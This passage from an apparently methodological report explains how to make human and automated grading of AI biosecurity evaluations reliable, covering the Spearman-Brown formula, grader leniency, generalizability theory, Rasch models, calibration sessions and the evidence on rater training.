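| Novelty | Whether an untested idea counts | Whether the idea does anything that existing methods can't |
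| Severity | Whether to assume that the plan works, and against which defences | How far the disease would spread against those defences |

Asking both graders to predict what would happen if a particular person tried the plan under particular conditions can show whether they disagree about the rubric or about the world. If they predict the same result but give different scores, the rubric is at fault, as would be the case with the two graders who found the same flaws but scored them 7 and 4. Different predictions mean that they disagree about the world, which no definition will change. The two sides of the tacit-knowledge dispute, for example, would still make different predictions about a novice with six months and an ordinary laboratory.

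Organisers can check the answer by rescoring. Suppose they take the 20 plans on which graders differed most, by an average of 4 points, and randomly split them into two sets of ten. A few weeks later, the same graders rescore the first set with the old rubric, then the second with a new version that specifies the user, the time available and the equipment. They work alone and don't see each other's scores.

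The organisers chose these plans because the gaps were unusually large, and such gaps tend to shrink on a second reading even without a new rubric. If the gap falls by 3 points to 1 in the second set, but only by half a point to 3.5 in the first, then about half a point of the improvement would have happened anyway and the new wording explains roughly 2.5 points. With only ten plans in each set, this estimate is rough, but it's much better than guessing. The graders should then make predictions for the plans on which they still disagree.

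It is unknown how much disagreement a better rubric would remove in a real biosecurity test. Si and colleagues used a form that defined each score in detail, yet their reviewers agreed little more often than chance. In Hesselberg and colleagues' analysis, the funder, programme, proposal and reviewer together explained less than half of the variation in disagreement. The rest combines different readings of the criteria with real ambiguity and ordinary inconsistency, so nobody can tell how much of it was avoidable. The researchers expect clearer criteria to bring only gradual improvement. Improving a rubric is still worth the effort, but it is unlikely to produce agreement on every answer.

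A rubric can also produce agreement by leaving out the difficult question of whether a real person could carry out the plan. If graders must assume that the user already has every material and skill, the virologist and the security specialist may both give the plan a 9, even though its feasibility is as uncertain as before. A developer who uses such a rubric should publish the assumption next to the score.

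## Deciding how many graders are enough

Most panels are small because few people know a dangerous organism well enough to tell whether a protocol would work, and confidentiality rules or security clearance requirements exclude some of them. Grading is also slow and expensive. Dev and colleagues gave research assistants four to six hours to grade 48 biology answers, or five to seven and a half minutes per answer, but a specialist checking every step of a long protocol may need an hour or more. Organisers can't keep adding graders until the scores look stable, so they need to know in advance how much each extra one would contribute.

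### What an extra grader adds

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of several graders' scores:

ρₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the reliability of one grader's scores and k is the number of graders. If ρ is 0.4, the formula gives these results.

| Graders per answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

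A reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers and 60% is noise. Averaging keeps the real differences but divides the noise by the number of graders. With three graders, the noise falls from 60 parts to 20, so the reliability of the average score is 40 / (40 + 20), or 0.67. Each additional grader adds less. A second grader raises reliability by 0.17, but going from four to six raises it by only 0.07, and reaching 0.90 would take 14 graders.

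The prediction is only as accurate as the estimate of one grader's reliability it starts from. A pilot with ten or twenty answers can easily leave a range as wide as 0.2 to 0.6 for that estimate, which means a panel would need anywhere from 3 to 16 graders to reach 0.80.

The formula also assumes that graders are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, showed that the formula works for long tests even if some questions are better than others, provided that the questions are random draws from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. The same reasoning applies to graders, so they don't have to be identical to count as interchangeable. In their simulations, the formula was sometimes too optimistic for short tests that measure several things at once, so it may also be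 too optimistic for a small panel that mixes virologists and security specialists.

Independence is harder to achieve, because people who trained together or share an employer often make the same mistakes. Suppose that 40% of the variation in a grader's scores comes from real differences between answers, 20% from opinions shared by everyone in the grader's laboratory, and 40% from personal error. Two colleagues from that laboratory share 60% of the variation, so their agreement suggests a reliability of 0.60, and the formula predicts 0.82 for three of them. But averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, so the true figure for three colleagues is 40 / (40 + 20 + 13.3), or 0.55, and no number of colleagues could raise it above 0.67. A panel from one employer could therefore appear more reliable than a mixed panel when it is actually less reliable.

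It must also be possible to find more graders of the same kind. *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) gives the example of measuring children's aggressiveness. If two trained students do the scoring, a researcher can train more students, but if the graders are the child's parents, it's pointless to calculate how reliable six parents' scores would be. It's also pointless to calculate the reliability of six graders if only three people in a country have permission to read the answers.

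### More answers can't replace more graders

The Spearman-Brown formula describes how well a panel distinguishes between answers. Many published results are instead averages over all the answers, and a larger pool of graders makes these averages less sensitive to individual graders' leniency. Suppose leniency varies between graders with a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point rubric. The average leniency of three randomly chosen graders then has a standard error of 1/√3, or about 0.58 points. Grading more answers doesn't reduce this error, because each grader brings the same leniency to every answer.

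The table shows the standard error of the average score when every grader reads every answer. It assumes variances of 2 for real differences between answers, 1 for differences in leniency between graders, and 3 for the remaining noise. If leniency doesn't count as error, one grader's reliability is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. With n answers and k graders, the standard error is √[2/n + 1/k + 3/(nk)].

| | 10 answers | 40 answers | 160 answers | Unlimited answers |
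|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grader | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 3 graders | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 6 graders | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Six graders who each read ten answers do about as well as three who each read 40, with half the work.

An ordinary confidence interval leaves out this error, as Gwet warned. For three graders and 160 answers, the usual calculation gives a standard error of 0.14 instead of 0.59, so the published interval would be about a quarter of the right width. Even 0.59 is optimistic, because it assumes the organisers know how much leniency varies. If they have to estimate that from the three graders' averages, the 95% interval widens from about ±1.1 points to about ±2.5.

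None of the biosecurity evaluations described above gives a figure for its graders' leniency, so the best evidence comes from other fields. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied a British examination for doctors, with 1,259 examiners and 10,145 candidates. Examiners' leniency accounted for 12% of the variation that they could attribute to candidates, tasks or examiners. Adjusting for leniency would have changed the result for 4.1% of candidates, even though each candidate saw ten examiners. A protocol with one or two graders has much less protection against an unusually lenient or harsh grader. McManus and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the exam, in which 46.3% of candidates passed when one particular examiner was involved and 66.0% passed otherwise.

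### When leniency cancels out

In an uplift study, leniency cancels out of the difference between the groups if the same graders score both, as one grader did in OpenAI's GPT-4 study. If each group has its own panel of three, the two panels' errors combine, and leniency alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.82 points. With a different single grader for each group, it is 1.41 points. When one group's score is compared with a fixed danger threshold, leniency doesn't cancel, so a panel of three has a standard error of 0.58 points.

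Even when the same graders score both groups, differences in leniency can bias the comparison if the graders read different proportions of each group. Suppose grader A reads 30 protocols from people with a model and 10 from people without one, while grader B reads 10 and 30. If A is two points more lenient than B, the group with the model gains a false advantage of one point. Giving each grader the same proportion of both groups avoids this.

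Leniency also doesn't cancel out if a grader is more generous to one group. Someone who likes long, polished writing might be lenient with protocols that a model helped to write and strict with the rest, even without knowing which are which. Organisers can look for this by calculating each grader's gap between the groups. Even equal leniency cancels out only in the difference between two averages, not in their ratio, and Anthropic calculates uplift as a ratio.

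### What noisy grading costs an uplift study

Even when leniency cancels, the remaining noise makes a real difference between groups harder to detect. Researchers often express a difference in standard deviations, and noise makes the standard deviation larger. Ellis gives the relationship:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.4, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations shrinks to 0.8 × √0.4, or about 0.51. (The difference in points doesn't shrink. It just becomes harder to distinguish from chance.)

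Studies usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided 5% test. A common rule of thumb is that each group then needs 16 divided by the square of the observed difference, measured in standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.8 standard deviations, a study with perfect scoring would need 16 / 0.64, or 25 people per group. With a single grader whose reliability is 0.4, the squared difference falls to 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.256, and the study would need 16 / 0.256, or about 63 people per group.

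Using more graders per protocol reduces the number of participants needed but increases the number of readings, where a reading is one grader scoring one protocol. The last column assumes that recruiting and supporting one participant costs as much as six readings.

| Graders per protocol | Reliability | People per group | Total readings | Total cost, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 63 | 126 | 882 |
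| 2 | 0.57 | 44 | 176 | 704 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 38 | 228 | 684 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 35 | 280 | 700 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 32 | 384 | 768 |

Three graders per protocol is cheapest here. Ellis gives a formula that finds the best number directly:

k = √[(1 − ρ)/ρ × b/c]

Here b is the cost of a participant before any grading and c is the cost of one reading. With ρ at 0.4 and b/c at 6, the best number of graders per protocol, k, is √(1.5 × 6), or 3. If a participant cost as much as 24 readings, k would be 6. If a participant cost as much as one reading, a single grader per protocol would be enough.

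Ellis uses this result to replace the conventional cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.80. He argues that the most efficient reliability is 1 minus the graders' share of the total cost. In the three-grader row, grading accounts for a third of the cost, so the target is 0.67, which is what three graders achieve. Going beyond the target can weaken a study. In Ellis's example, a budget pays for 50 participants at the efficient reliability of 0.60. Raising reliability to 0.90 would take six times as much measurement, leaving money for only 16 participants and cutting the chance of detecting the difference from 80% to 66%. He limits this standard to comparisons between groups. A decision about one plan needs higher reliability, because having many other participants doesn't correct an error in that plan's score.

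By the same arithmetic, unreliable grading makes it harder for small trials to detect differences. OpenAI's 2024 study had 25 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations on a single task with perfect scoring. If its grader's reliability was 0.4, the true difference would have had to be about 1.26 standard deviations. In even smaller trials, sample size can be a bigger problem than grading. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either a pre-launch version of the Beam model or another model, Kimi K3. Because of the small sample and one significant outlier, the developer concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. Another independent score for the outlying protocol could help show whether the participant or the grading was unusual, though it wouldn't make up for the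 small sample.

When a model writes the answers, generating more of them costs almost nothing, and nearly all the expense is in reading them. Ellis's formula then favours one grader per answer and as many answers as possible. The advice changes if the aim is to find out which of two autograders comes closer to human judgement. In simulations of such comparisons, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more ratings per item helped most when the measure was the average size of the error, while more items helped most when it was a count of wins. Using the average error and 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 human ratings per item, far more than any biosecurity panel could provide.

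### Sharing out the reading

Suppose six graders each have time for 20 readings, 120 in total. They could all read the same 20 answers, all read ten shared answers and split another 60 among them, or each read 20 answers that nobody else reads. The table uses the same variances as before, but its reliability figures now count leniency as error.

| Design | Answers covered | Standard error of the average score | Reliability of one answer's score |
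|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything | 20 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Ten shared answers, the rest split | 70 | 0.48 | 0.75 if shared, 0.33 if not |
| One grader per answer | 120 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

One grader per answer gives the most precise average because it covers the most answers, but, as with TwistDNA, nobody could calculate agreement from those scores. If the organisers assigned answers at random, they could roughly estimate each grader's leniency by comparing the graders' averages. If they assigned answers by specialty, a low average could mean either a strict grader or a weak set of answers. Scores for individual answers would also be unreliable, which matters when the aim is to find the most dangerous one.

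Having every grader score the same answers is best for measuring agreement and for judging individual answers, but it leaves many answers unread. Having the graders share some answers and split the rest is usually a good compromise. The average score is nearly as precise as with one grader per answer, and the ten shared answers show how closely the graders agree and which of them are strict.

Graders don't all have to read the same answers, as long as a chain of shared answers connects them. McManus and colleagues explain that if examiner A works with B, B with C, and C with D, analysts can put all four on one scale. If E, F, G and H work only with each other at a second centre, analysts can't tell which group is stricter until one of them, such as E, travels to examine with A. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes such a design, in which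 graders 1 and 2 read the first answer, graders 2 and 3 read the next, and so on.

In biosecurity, secrecy can easily leave panels of graders with no answers in common. If British and American graders may each read only their own government's answers, no statistical method can tell whether lower scores come from a stricter panel or a weaker model. Having both panels grade a few harmless protocols would link their scores, assuming graders are as strict about harmless protocols as they are about those involving pathogens.

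There is no well-founded rule for the size of the shared set. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, cites a recommendation to use at least five shared graders and five shared tasks when linking two tests, but notes that the recommendation's author gave no basis for it. With the variances used here, ten shared answers give a standard error of 0.77 points for the difference in leniency between two graders, which is enough to notice a gap of two or three points but not one. Fifty shared answers would reduce the standard error to 0.35.

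Organisers should mix the shared answers in with the others and spread them through the grading period. Otherwise graders may take extra care over them, and agreement on those answers won't represent agreement on the rest.

### Planning with generalizability theory

The Spearman-Brown formula can predict the effect on reliability of changing only one thing at a time, such as the number of graders. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, a study of doctors rating medical advice posted online, notes this limit after finding that five doctors may be too few. Generalizability theory can predict the effect of changing the number of graders and the number of items together.

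The method has two stages. In the first, a generalizability study, several graders score the same answers, and an analyst splits the variation in their scores into parts. The variances of 2 for answers, 1 for leniency and 3 for the remainder are the kind of result this stage produces. In the next stage, a decision study, the analyst puts those figures into formulas for designs that nobody has run yet:

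- Reliability for ranking answers: 2 / (2 + 3/k)
- Reliability for comparing each answer with a fixed pass mark: 2 / (2 + 1/k + 3/k)

With three graders, reliability is 0.67 for ranking answers and 0.60 for judging them against a pass mark. The first figure matches the Spearman-Brown prediction. The second is lower because it also counts differences in graders' leniency, which can affect whether an answer passes.

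A test with several tasks needs more terms, because a model may be good at one task and poor at another, and a grader may be strict about only one kind of task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used this approach to compare 16 designs for scoring student essays. With two tasks and two graders, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI graders. The people varied more in how strict they were overall, but the AI graders were less consistent about particular students and tasks. Adding tasks improved reliability for both. A biosecurity panel might therefore gain more from reading answers to a second task than from rereading answers to the first.

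The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the graders as a sample from a larger group. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* treats its graders as a random sample from an infinite pool of interchangeable people. This is the right choice if a developer wants to claim that "experts" consider a plan infeasible. Treating the graders as fixed makes the error look smaller, but the result then covers only those particular graders' opinions. Organisers tend to recruit people they know, so most biosecurity panels are not random samples, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than either calculation suggests.

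No analysis can recover information that researchers didn't collect. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, each medical student had a different set of assessors, and no assessor scored two students. The researchers therefore couldn't separate an assessor's general leniency from their opinion of a particular student. Assigning one grader per protocol creates a similar problem, even if each grader reads many protocols, because the grader's reaction to a protocol can't be separated from the protocol's quality.

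### Models with grader effects

Once grading is finished, a statistical model can estimate each grader's leniency and adjust for it. The most popular is the many-facet Rasch model. In the version that Uto describes, it can be written as:

log(chance of score m / chance of score m − 1) = quality − task difficulty − grader severity − step difficulty

Severity is how strictly a grader scores, and step difficulty is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* used a many-facet Rasch model on a test for managers. The strictest and most lenient of its five graders were 0.68 units apart on the model's logarithmic scale, so for the same answer, the lenient grader's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about twice the strict grader's.

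Small panels need some protection against overcorrection. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends a hierarchical model, which assumes that graders' severities come from a common distribution. The model pulls each grader's estimated severity towards the group average, most strongly for graders with few scores. With the variances used above, a grader who scored two points below the panel on three answers would get an estimated severity of about 1 point, because half the gap is probably noise. If the gap were the same after 27 answers, the estimate would be 1.8 points.

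Dubois and colleagues' framework can also show why agreement is low. In a simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero for a group of people and autograders. It rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's general leniency, so the graders had mostly been using the scale differently. If alpha had stayed low, the graders would have been disagreeing about particular answers. The model can include terms for that kind of disagreement too, but estimating them for each grader and answer requires repeated scores, which biosecurity panels rarely have.

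Adjusting for individual graders can change a study's conclusion. Dev and colleagues compared an autograder with their three research assistants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the autograder's average error was 0.053 smaller than the assistants', which was statistically significant. After they controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap fell to 0.015 and was no longer significant. With only three assistants, one weak grader can make human graders in general look worse than they are.

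These models won't help much if leniency explains as little of the disagreement as it did in the Norwegian grant reviews. McManus and colleagues prefer to pair strict examiners with lenient ones instead of adjusting marks afterwards, because the raw marks can then decide who passes. A biosecurity panel could do the same once its graders have scored enough of the same answers to show who is strict.

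### Spending a fixed number of grading hours

Suppose a team has 300 hours of specialists' time and each reading takes two hours. The team could plan its 150 readings like this.

1. **Decide what the scores are for.** An average to compare with a danger threshold, a difference between two groups and a search for the single most dangerous plan all need different designs.

2. **Run a pilot.** If three graders score the same ten answers, the pilot uses 30 readings and leaves 120. The team can then estimate the variances for answers, leniency and remaining noise. These estimates will be rough, so it should repeat the later steps with each variance halved and doubled. If the best design stays the same, the roughness doesn't matter much.

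3. **Recruit more people before assigning more readings to each.** Six graders with 20 readings each are better than three with 40, unless the extra three are much less qualified. Graders from different employers are worth some extra trouble, because their errors are less likely to match.

4. **Choose the design.** For a threshold, all six graders can read ten shared answers and split another 60. For an uplift study, every grader should read the same proportion of both groups, and Ellis's formula gives the number of readings per protocol. To find the most dangerous plan, one grader can read each of 60 plans, and four other graders can then read the 15 with the highest scores. The team should rank those 15 by the new scores alone, because it chose them partly for first scores that may have been too generous.

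5. **Check whether the result could settle the question.** With ten shared answers and 60 split, the average would have a margin of about ±0.9 points. That is enough if the danger threshold is 5 and the team expects an average near 3.5. If it expects 4.5, six graders can't settle the matter, because leniency alone would leave a margin of ±0.8 even with unlimited answers. Getting below ±0.5 would take at least 16 graders. It's better to find this out before spending the 300 hours, while the team can still recruit more people or choose a comparison in which leniency cancels out.

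An autograder can do the first round of a search and free up specialists' time, but it matters which answers the specialists then check. For each task, Pencharz and colleagues had two experts grade five randomly chosen answers that the autograder had judged feasible. In the petunia task, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked. Checking only answers that the autograder passed can reveal those it overrated, but not good ones it wrongly rejected. In a search for dangerous plans, missing one is the more serious mistake, so experts should also check some answers that the autograder failed.

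## Training graders and repairing the rubric

Adding graders averages out their individual errors, but it doesn't help much if they all struggle with the same unclear rubric. The usual remedy is a calibration session, where graders meet before or during grading to score the same sample answers and compare their reasons. These sessions are good at exposing faults in a rubric, but the evidence that they make people better graders is more mixed.

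### What a rubric achieves by itself

In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024), 28 computing students graded programs with a rubric that King's College London had used for years on a first-year programming assignment. The students worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 programs from F to A++. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.22 for whether the programs worked correctly, and less than 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation.

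These alphas are low partly because about 90% of the grades were B− or better. Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales, averaged about 0.6. But some disagreements were large by any measure. In the most consistent group, one program got a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. It did the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which had no visible function. Two graders considered this a serious fault, while the other two hardly penalised it.

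Grades in the middle of the scale were the least consistent. The rubric defined the extremes fairly clearly but described the middle grades with words such as "some" and "majority", which graders could read differently. A rubric can't prevent every disagreement, however. One program got two Fs, an A and an A+, probably because two graders hadn't removed some faulty files that stopped it from running.

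Twenty-one of the 28 students had never graded before, so biosecurity specialists might well do better. But specialists would have the same trouble with a rubric that gives 5 points for "most" of the necessary steps.

### A calibration procedure

Organisers can calibrate a panel in seven steps.

1. Draft the rubric. It should describe the user, define feasibility and ask about one thing per criterion. Persaud and colleagues list the order of steps among the difficulties in designing rubrics, so the drafters should decide whether a correct step in the wrong place earns credit. If they can't agree on what a feasible answer must contain, they should settle that before using up graders' time.

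2. Choose sample answers from poor to excellent, with extra ones near the pass mark. Twenty-four would allow three rounds of eight. It helps to include pairs that differ in only one respect, such as whether they give the antibiotic concentration, because the gap between a grader's two scores shows what that omission costs. If nobody can supply an excellent answer, the top of the scale remains untested and the final report should say so.

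3. Have graders score the samples alone. They should all have the same files, and note the passage that earned or lost each point. Nobody should see an official score first. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, interviewed 16 medical examiners and noted that those who knew the expert panel's score in advance engaged less with the example.

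4. Compare scores and reasons, starting with the largest gaps. Graders who gave the same score should explain themselves too, since they may have had incompatible reasons.

5. Revise the rubric only where a disagreement has exposed a fault, then check that the new wording gives sensible scores to the earlier samples. More detail isn't always better. Dev and colleagues found that autograders became less accurate when the researchers split a rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, though people may respond differently.

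6. Repeat the exercise on fresh samples. Graders remember what the group decided about the old ones, so agreement on those shows little.

7. Fix the rubric before live grading, and keep the samples out of the live set. If a live answer later uses a valid method that nobody foresaw, the organisers can amend the rubric, but they must then rescore every answer that the change affects.

The fourth step matters most because different causes of disagreement call for different responses. Graders could disagree about the protocol for putting an ampicillin-resistance plasmid into *E. coli* for all of these reasons.

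| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One grader overlooks the heat step | Correct the score and leave the rubric alone |
| Unclear wording | The answer has troubleshooting advice but no controls, and one criterion covers both | Split the criterion in two |
| A disputed fact | Graders disagree about whether five minutes' recovery is enough | Look it up or test it |
| Different priorities | Graders disagree about whether a missing control matters as much as a wrong temperature | Decide what the score is for, and write the decision down |

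Organisers can stop the training rounds when a round reveals no new problems with the rubric's wording and the remaining gaps between graders' scores are too small to affect the conclusion. They should also stop if the gaps persist for two rounds and the graders' reasons show that they disagree about the biology. No rubric can remove this disagreement, and another meeting would mainly pressure someone to give way.

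Repeating training rounds until alpha reaches 0.80 is a mistake, because alpha varies a great deal by chance when each round has eight answers. If a panel whose true alpha is below 0.80 has a 20% chance of reaching 0.80 in any one round, it has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. The published alpha should therefore come from independent scores of live answers, not from the round that ended the training.

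### The petunia rubric

Experts tested the rubric for the long-form tasks that Pencharz and colleagues designed for the UK AI Security Institute. Each score on its ten-point scale also requires everything the lower scores require, and an answer that scores 5 counts as feasible. To score even 1 on the petunia task, an answer had to identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables and propose putting the gene for a resistant version into the chloroplast. The autograder checked the requirements from the lowest score up and stopped at the first one that the answer failed. It graded each answer ten times, and the researchers took the median.

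The autograder judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are out of date. Two experts checked five of the passed answers for each task and lowered more than 70% of the scores on the petunia task.

If they checked only five, that means at least four answers. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to over 99%, so the experts found a problem but couldn't measure how common it was. Pencharz and colleagues also don't report how many answers fell below 5, so readers can't correct the 86%.

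The experts and the autograder often disagreed over the rule that an answer must name its vector. The experts marked down answers with a generic vector, while the autograder tended to be lenient. Grading each answer ten times and taking the median didn't help, because a median removes random variation but not a mistake that most of the runs share.

Pencharz and colleagues describe two possible repairs.

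| What the experts conclude | Change to the rubric | Effect on an answer with a generic vector |
|---|---|---|
| The name isn't necessary | Remove the requirement | The experts' score rises towards the autograder's |
| The name is essential | State that a generic vector is incorrect | The autograder's score falls towards the experts' |

Both repairs should improve agreement, so the choice between them depends on whether the intended user could choose a suitable vector without help. Organisers could test this by giving the instructions to several people with the right level of training and asking which vector they would order. If naming the vector helps but isn't essential, a third option is to require it only for scores above 5, so that omitting it lowers the score but doesn't get the answer rated infeasible.

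The 70% figure compares experts with an autograder. Pencharz and colleagues don't report how far the two experts agreed with each other, and that figure would mostly have measured how clear the rubric was, because the experts kept to its wording.

Pencharz and colleagues worried about overfitting their rubric to a small set of experts, whose opinions determined how much each requirement affected the chance of success and where to draw the feasibility line. Such a rubric can produce very consistent scores while reflecting the habits of two or three laboratories, so the researchers would prefer one based on the consensus of a larger group.

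They did find that the autograder's scores correlated strongly with experts' scores, but only after revising the rubric and the autograder's instructions several times. Little of that work carried over to new tasks. Problems like the one with the vector were also hard to foresee, and tended to appear when newer models gave more detailed answers. A panel that has calibrated on one model's answers may therefore need to calibrate again for the next model.

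### What training achieves

The best-studied method is frame-of-reference training. Graders learn what each level of quality looks like, practise on examples and find out how far their scores were from the correct ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 analysis and concluded that this training makes scores more accurate.

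Another method trains people to observe closely and remember specific details. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* reports that the 1994 analysis found this training improved scoring accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations, though few studies have tested it. Most of this research is about rating employees, and participants are often students watching short videos, so the effects may not carry over to specialists reading protocols.

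Training can have a large effect when graders have misunderstood the scale. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the nine-point scale for US research grants. The ICC was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it, and professors who watched it chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who did not. Experienced reviewers, who had served on an average of 19 panels, were no more accurate than novices, although they considered themselves more familiar with the scale.

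But the professors only matched four short descriptions, taken word for word from the official definitions, to numbers on the scale. They didn't read any proposals. Sattler and colleagues call this a best case, and with only four items, the confidence intervals for the two ICCs overlap widely. The study is still useful to biosecurity organisers because even experts may need to be told what each number means, and explaining it takes a few minutes.

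Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, studied a task more like biosecurity grading. German physicians used a three-point scale to judge whether other doctors' written reports on patients' capacity for work were well reasoned. After a structured three-day course, 26 physicians new to the task had an average agreement of 60% and a kappa of 0.39. An earlier group of 19 had an average agreement of 40% and a kappa of 0.12 after a less structured two-day course.

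The difference in percent agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and the researchers hadn't assigned physicians to the courses at random. Each physician also scored only three reports after training. An earlier evaluation with 19 physicians and many more reports had found a reliability of 0.37, almost the same as after the new course. So it is unclear how much the extra structure helped, and agreement was still low after three days of training.

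Training may help weak graders most. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physiotherapists either to two 90-minute online training sessions or to study the rubric alone. The participants scored videos of a practical exam, and the researchers used weighted kappa to compare their scores with the correct ones.

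| Group | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, less accurate at first | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Untrained, less accurate at first | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, more accurate at first | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Untrained, more accurate at first | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The less accurate graders improved by 0.25 with training, but similar graders improved by 0.14 without it, so training accounts for roughly 0.11 of the immediate gain. The gap between the two groups looks larger a month later, but the trained group had discussed two of the three videos in that final test during the training sessions, so some of those graders may have remembered the answers.

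Results from other medical exams are less encouraging. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects, with no clear advantage for longer courses. The largest and most rigorous was a 2026 trial by Yeates and others, with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. In the 35-minute training, examiners watched two sample performances, heard the reasons for the official scores and discussed them. Training didn't improve accuracy overall, but it improved scoring of a borderline performance and reduced the variation among outlying examiners. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training and found no significant effect on reliability or validity.

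The benefit for borderline performances was only a secondary result of the 2026 trial, but it's encouraging for tests with a pass mark. It also supports choosing many sample answers near that mark.

Several studies in the review found that training made examiners stricter. If an untrained panel graded last year's model and a trained panel graded this year's, the new model could appear less capable than it is. Organisers who introduce training partway through a series of tests should have the trained graders rescore some of the old answers.

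Nobody knows how long the effects of training would last in a biosecurity panel. None of the 20 studies tested refresher courses, and *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial in which the benefits of training journal reviewers didn't last. Individual feedback may not be worth the extra work. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* found that, in real grant reviews, reviewers who received personal reports on their scoring agreed no better than those who received a general report. On this evidence, calibration is worth a few hours to clear up misunderstandings and catch unusual graders, but it probably won't raise poor agreement to a good level.

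### Checking one grader over time

Graders can also disagree with their own earlier scores. Messer and colleagues gave each group of graders two batches of programs, two weeks apart, and secretly repeated one program from the first batch in the second. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. The correctness grade changed by an average of 1.79 steps on a 14-step scale. Yet 24 of the 28 graders said in interviews that they had been consistent.

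Hidden repeats like this can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how strictly someone scores. Here is how two graders' scores changed for five answers that they read early and again late.

| | Changes in score | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader D | −1, −1, −2, 0, −1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grader E | +2, −2, +1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Grader D has become stricter by about a point. Grader E's standard hasn't changed, but E's individual scores are unreliable. Another calibration session might correct D's drift, whereas E's scores need to be averaged with other graders' scores.

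A few repeat scores can reveal only large drift. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, six repeat scores measure one grader's drift to within about ±1.1 points. Pooling six repeat scores from each of six graders narrows this to about ±0.5 points for any drift the whole panel shares.

Six of the 28 graders noticed the repeated program, and one of them assumed plagiarism and changed both sets of grades to F. A long protocol may be even easier to recognise. Organisers should warn graders that similar or identical answers may appear, ask them to score each one afresh, and leave as much time as possible between the two readings.

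Another way to check is to give every grader the same few sample answers at intervals. In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) compared medical examiners at different sites by filming volunteer students and having all the examiners score the films. The timing of the samples can also reveal drift. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* draws on an exam in which half of one set of examiners scored films A and B early and C and D late, while the other half did the reverse. If the same films receive lower scores on average when scored late, the examiners have probably become stricter. If everyone had watched the films in the same order, low scores for C and D might only have meant that those performances were worse.

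Grading answers in random order limits the damage from undetected drift. Suppose a grader becomes steadily stricter, by one point in total, and reads all of one model's answers before another's. The second model would appear half a point worse even if the answers were equally good. Shuffling the answers separately for each grader largely removes this bias. It also spreads out contrast effects, such as an average protocol seeming excellent after three very poor ones.

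If the checks show drift, organisers can hold a short session using the original samples and have the grader rescore the answers from the affected period. The session shouldn't use live answers, because discussing those is part of settling disagreements and needs its own rules.

### Agreement produced by training

The most serious objection to calibration is that graders can end up agreeing because they have all learned one person's opinion. If a respected kanamycin specialist led the session on the ampicillin plasmid, all six graders might learn to give 0 for the five-minute recovery, and so agree on the wrong score.

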